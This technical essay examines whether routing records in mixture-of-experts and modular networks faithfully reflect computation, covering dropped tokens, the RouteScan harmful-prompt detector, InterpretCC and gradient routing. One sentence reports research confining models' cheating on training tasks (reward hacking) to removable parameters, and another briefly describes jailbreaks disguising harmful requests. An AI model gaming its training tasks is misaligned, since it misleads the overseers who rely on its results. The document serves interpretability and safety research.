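A record of the router's choices can be correct and still list an expert that never processed the token. In some mixture-of-experts models, engineers limit how many tokens an expert can process in one batch, so that a heavily used expert doesn't delay the others. Tokens over the limit skip the expert, and the residual stream carries them to the next layer without that expert's output.

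Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. In a batch of 100 tokens, an equal share is 25 per expert, and the engineers might limit each expert to 30. If the router picks expert A for 40 tokens, expert A processes 30 of them and skips ten, but a log of the router's choices lists expert A for all 40.

Which tokens module A skips can depend on other users' text in the same batch. An auditor who reran one user's prompt alone might find that A processed every token routed to it. The router's choices in that layer would match the saved record, but the layer's output could differ from the original. For the record to show what was run, the software would have to log which of those choices it carried out.

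### Evidence from the hardware

The graphics processor provides some evidence, independent of the software's log, of which experts ran. It starts more threads (small units of parallel work) for an expert with more tokens to process. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted these threads while OLMoE read prompts and compared them with the software's count of the tokens sent to each expert. Across 4,923 calls to experts, the number of threads rose in direct proportion to the number of tokens.

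Hardware counts could therefore show that a saved record lists too many or too few tokens for an expert. They could also reveal dropped tokens. As Lv and colleagues note, the counts for a layer add up to the number of tokens times k only if the software drops none. With 1,000 tokens and k = 8, the total should be 8,000, so a total of 7,900 would mean the software hadn't carried out 100 of the router's choices. But the counts don't show which tokens an expert processed, so they wouldn't reveal that two tokens' entries had been swapped in the record.

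Lv and colleagues use the counts to detect harmful requests without reading them. For each prompt, RouteScan calculates each expert's share of the work in each layer. It passes these shares, with a few statistics about how evenly the work was spread, to a simple classifier trained on labelled prompts.

The researchers tested four models on two types of graphics processor, each time using a collection of harmful prompts left out of training. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

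The classifier was about 85 per cent accurate in the hardest test. If half the test prompts were harmful, the published scores imply that it flagged about one in six harmless prompts. At that rate, a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful would get more than 150 false alarms for every harmful request.

RouteScan shows only a correlation between routing and harmful requests. Lv and colleagues didn't force or block any routing choices, so their results can't show whether the experts they measured contribute to harmful answers. They also collected the counts before the model began to answer, so the classifier can't distinguish a request that the model will refuse from one that it will fulfil. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* presents a design that does trace how earlier routing information affects later choices, but it warns that the resulting record doesn't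 guarantee that a model is safe.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. The researchers made the harmless prompts by replacing dangerous words in the harmful ones, so sentence structure can't explain the result, but vocabulary might. They also tested the classifier on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. For two kinds of jailbreak absent from training, the AUROC was at least 0.954. This makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, but the harmless prompts apparently had no disguise, so the classifier may have learned to recognize any disguised prompt, harmful or not.

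Researchers could use forced routing to test whether the choice of experts affects the answer. They would run a harmful prompt through the experts that the model chose for its harmless version and see whether the answer changed.

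## Design conditions for a faithful record

Engineers can design a network so that its routing record supports more of the five claims. Each claim has a different design requirement, and most of these requirements make a network less accurate, harder to train or more work to build.

### Running only the chosen modules

A record of chosen modules matches the modules that ran only if the network uses hard selection and the software doesn't compute the modules left out. Shazeer and colleagues' mixture-of-experts layer meets both conditions because they designed it to avoid that computation. However, hard selection makes the router difficult to train.

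Some designers avoid this difficulty by training with soft selection and switching to hard selection once the network is in use. The finished network's record can still be accurate, but modules that always ran together in training may have come to depend on one another, as Rossigneux and Haroun found. Hard selection during training avoids this mismatch between training and use.

### Separate inputs for each module

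Completeness is much easier to achieve if each module receives only its own part of the input, keeps its own state, and reads from other modules through a few logged connections. The output should also be a sum of separate contributions. If module A contributes 2 and module B contributes 3 to an output of 5, a reader can tell how much came from each. But if a later layer multiplies them to get 6, the output can't be split into a part from each.

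InterpretCC, which Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) present in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, comes close to meeting these conditions. Its sub-networks never read from one another, so there are no reads to log. In the main example, it predicts whether a student will pass an online course, using 45 features of the student's weekly activity, such as the number of video clicks. The version called group routing works like this:

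1. People sort the features into groups, with each feature in exactly one group.
2. A gate receives all the features and gives each group a weight.
3. Groups that score below a threshold get a weight of zero.
4. Each remaining group goes to its own sub-network, which receives no other features and makes a prediction.
5. The network adds up the predictions in proportion to their weights.

The output is therefore

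y = Σ gᵢ(x) · fᵢ(xᵢ), summed over the chosen groups,

where x contains all the features, xᵢ contains only those in group i, fᵢ is the sub-network for that group, and gᵢ(x) is its weight. A simpler version, feature gating, selects individual features and passes them all to one network.

Swamy and colleagues describe the explanations as guaranteed to be faithful. They give the example that a student's regularity and video watching were the only two aspects selected, and that the model used no others. The second claim is too strong, because the gate uses every feature. Suppose the regularity sub-network gives the student a 0.9 chance of passing and the video sub-network gives 0.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.69. If the student had posted more in the forum, the gate might have reversed the weights, making the prediction 0.41. The record would list the same two groups in both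 cases, although forum activity had changed the prediction from a pass to a fail.

Logging the weights closes part of this gap. Anyone with the features, weights and sub-networks could then recompute the prediction without the gate, but would still not know how the gate produced the weights. Swamy and colleagues deliberately left the gate unexplained because they think a teacher can act on which features a prediction used, but not on why the gate selected them. That is reasonable for a teacher, but an auditor may also need to know why the gate selected those features.

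### Accuracy and the teachers' verdict

The table compares InterpretCC with ordinary networks on eight tasks. For the four courses, each figure is the mean of two accuracies, one for students who passed and one for students who failed, because fewer than 30 per cent passed.

| Task | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course "DSP" | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course "Geo" | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
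| Course "HWTS" | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course "VA" | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Artificial data | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The only clear loss was on breast cancer, where feature gating apparently discarded measurements needed for the prediction. The gains from group routing on the courses are less certain than they look, because Swamy and colleagues tried three ways of grouping the features and the table gives only the best one for each course. With a single grouping for all four courses, average accuracy would be about 75 to 78 per cent, depending on the grouping, compared with about 76 for the ordinary networks. Networks with separate inputs therefore seem to lose little accuracy on small tasks with meaningful features, but these results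 are weak evidence about large language models.

Someone also has to define the groups, and a poor grouping makes the record misleading. For text, the researchers sorted words into the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. In film reviews, the sub-network for "language" received a high average weight. The researchers suspect this class collected words that had little to do with any Dewey class. If they are right, an entry for "language" doesn't mean the review discussed language.

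They also showed 56 teachers predictions for four students, with explanations from four designs. One was a neural additive model (NAM), which has a small network for every feature and adds up all the results. Another was a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts and explains each prediction with them. The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

| | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
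|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Overall | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

The teachers preferred feature gating overall, although the researchers acknowledge that the way they presented the explanations may have influenced the scores. The ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The teachers rated "completeness" by whether an explanation seemed detailed enough, and they gave NAM a low score even though its explanation covers every feature that contributes to the prediction.

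### Choosing which data train a module

Separate inputs limit what a module can do, but they don't determine its job. Training has to tie the module to a particular job if the module is to be causally relevant and keep a stable function. Researchers can do this by supervising intermediate outputs, as Subramanian and colleagues did, or by controlling which training examples can change which parameters.

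Training normally computes a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each parameter would change the error, and then adjusts all the parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of this gradient with a mask that depends on the training example. In a simple version, the software replaces a layer's result a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where the mask m is 1 or 0, and stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The expression equals a in either case, so the example passes through the network as usual. With m = 1, the example can update the parameters that produced a. With m = 0, it can't update them through that layer's result.

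Gradient routing doesn't choose which modules run, so it produces no routing record. Instead, a person decides which data train each module. Hard selection also affects which data train a module, because an expert that doesn't process a token doesn't learn from it, but there the learned router makes the decision. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) points out that once a model routes different languages to different experts, its training updates become separate too.

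### Deleting the virology neurons

Cloud and colleagues tested whether they could confine knowledge of virology to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter language model. They picked 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed the updates from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons.

They then trained the damaged model for 32 steps on general web text, to restore its ordinary abilities, and for 20 more on two virology examples, to see whether its knowledge of the subject came back. The table shows the prediction error at each stage:

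| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Right after the deletion, the error had risen more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). Evidently, either the neurons were used for much more than virology or the rest of the model had come to depend on them. Virology was affected more only after further training, when its error was 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Some of that gap may exist because the model had only two virology examples to relearn from. The experiment is therefore evidence that much of the virology knowledge was in the chosen neurons, but not that they were used only for virology.

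The second row is evidence of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The error on virology stayed high even without the 20 tokens, so the neurons had apparently learned related material that nobody had assigned to them. In another experiment, the researchers routed the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream, which also became associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida.

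Absorption helps someone who wants to delete a capability, because incomplete labels may be enough. But it makes the record harder to interpret, because a module labelled "California" may also respond to other states. The label shows only which data the designers assigned to the module, so they would still have to test what the module learned.

In another experiment, they also trained a router, a gate that blended an agent's two experts. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid that contained a diamond square and a ghost square. When the researchers could observe which square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from that attempt, and the gate learned to activate that expert.

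The researchers could then make the agent seek diamonds by using only the diamond expert, which is a form of forced routing. When they could observe about 5 per cent of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much observation. If such a network used hard selection, the name "diamond expert" in its record would refer to a job the designers had chosen and tested.

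### Keeping the job inside the module

Tying a job to one module also helps with causal relevance, because if no other module has learned the job, none can take over when that module is removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rest of a network learns anyway. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved some parameters for Spanish, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so these could update any parameter. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled number.

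The same method confined knowledge of biology in a model trained on Wikipedia to a reserved part of each layer, consisting of one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 neurons. After the researchers deleted these parts, restoring the model's normal performance on biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after a conventional method for removing knowledge from a finished model. The method required about 5 per cent more computation during training to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

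Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject a separate module that an operator can switch off. A core part always runs, and a layer's output is the sum of the core's result and the results of the modules that are on. On children's stories, they compared this design with models that had never trained on the removed topics. Their measure was the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same error:

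| | Separate modules | Models trained without the removed topics |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One removed topic | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The removed topic still scored 0.61, presumably because much of the skill of predicting a story is common to all topics. The design also worked with up to 20 modules and in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues caution that clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap, and that later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, might weaken it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to behaviour in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They confined cheating on training tasks to removable parameters in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and up to 32 billion when the model learned from examples.

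In Roland and colleagues' design, the operator chooses the modules, and the same choice applies to every token. If the virology module is off, a reader can conclude that it contributed nothing to the answer, but if it is on, the record doesn't show whether the answer depended on it. The choice is easy to explain but reveals little about individual inputs, as with the image networks that Rosenbaum and colleagues routed by task label.

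### Training a network to match a program

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train a network to behave like a stated causal model, such as a short program with named intermediate steps. The designers pair each step with a part of the network, and training then repeats the following procedure:

1. Run the network on one input and save the value of a paired part.
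2. Run it on a second input, but replace that part's value with the saved one.
3. Make the same replacement in the program.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to the program's.

Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It answers correctly for all four possible inputs. The program simply stores each input in its own step, which the designers pair with h₁ and h₂, and checks whether both are true.

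For the input (false, true), h₂ is 0.5. Replacing h₁ with its value for (true, false), 0.45, makes both steps in the program true, so the program outputs "true", but the network's total is 0.95 and it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible replacements fail in this way. After one training update, none do, and the network's outputs for ordinary inputs stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training error reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly describes how the network works at the level of the program's named steps. But someone has to supply the program and the pairing between its steps and parts of the network, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different pairings can give different results.

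The unpaired parts could also affect the output. A stricter version of the training, which *InterpBench* (2024) used to build small transformers with known inner workings, also requires that changes to the unpaired parts leave the output the same. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the strict version to 30 programs, 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

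### Module size and record length

A faithful record may still explain very little if the modules it lists are large and opaque. In the text version of InterpretCC, each sub-network is a small language model. The record shows which of these models ran, but not how they reached their predictions.

Smaller modules are easier to describe, but they make the record longer. Suppose a network has a billion parameters in its modules and uses 5 per cent of them for each token. With 20 modules of 50 million parameters, each token needs one entry. With 20,000 modules of 50,000 parameters, it needs 1,000 entries. If every parameter were its own module, the record would have 50 million entries per token and be no easier to read than an ordinary network's activity. Ternovtsii and Bilak could label each of their tiny experts with a few words, but up to 12 are active in each of eight layers, so a token can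 have 96 entries.

The teachers rated explanations based on single features and on groups of features as about equally concise (3.68 and 3.72), but rated the single-feature explanations as more complete (3.67 and 3.10). This is slight evidence that people prefer finer detail when the list is short. Feature gating typically selected only about 10 per cent of the 45 features, so the ratings don't show how people would cope with hundreds of entries. The two kinds of explanation also came from different networks.

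Large modules are less of a problem when the reader wants to rule something out. If group routing leaves out the forum features, no sub-network used them, however opaque the sub-networks are. The features could have affected the prediction only through the gate. Likewise, an operator who switches off the virology module doesn't need to understand its parameters, provided tests have shown what the model can no longer do without it.

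### Four designs compared

In the table, "pure composition" means the routing loop of Rosenbaum and colleagues, and "gated sub-networks" means InterpretCC's group routing. Reproducibility depends more on the software than on the design, and it matters less if the record is saved during the run.

| Claim | Pure composition | Recurrent Independent Mechanisms | Mixture-of-experts language models | Gated sub-networks |
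|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Holds if the stored choice also determines which module runs. | Fails in the published software, which computes updates for every module. | Holds if the software also logs the tokens that an expert skipped. | Holds in use if the software skips the unchosen sub-networks. Training uses soft selection. |
| Completeness | Holds for the modules, but not for fixed layers before the loop. | Fails, because active modules and the output layer read inactive modules' states. | Unchosen experts add nothing for that token, but the record omits attention, the residual stream and shared experts. | Holds for the final sum if the weights are logged, but the gate uses every feature. |
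| Causal relevance | Not guaranteed. A chosen module may change nothing. | Not guaranteed. Other modules may make up for a missing one. | Varies with the expert and the text. Many entries are probably redundant. | Easier to test, because each contribution is separate, but a small one may not change the prediction. |
| Stable function | Not guaranteed. | Not guaranteed. The link between modules and balls weakened during training. | Weak. One expert often handles several unrelated features. | Partial. A module's inputs limit its job but don't determine it. |
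| Reproducibility | Holds if the router's choices involve no randomness and no near-ties. | Near-ties between modules could change the active set. | Often fails for some entries when a different program repeats the run. | Holds if the gate adds no random noise in use and no score is close to the threshold. |
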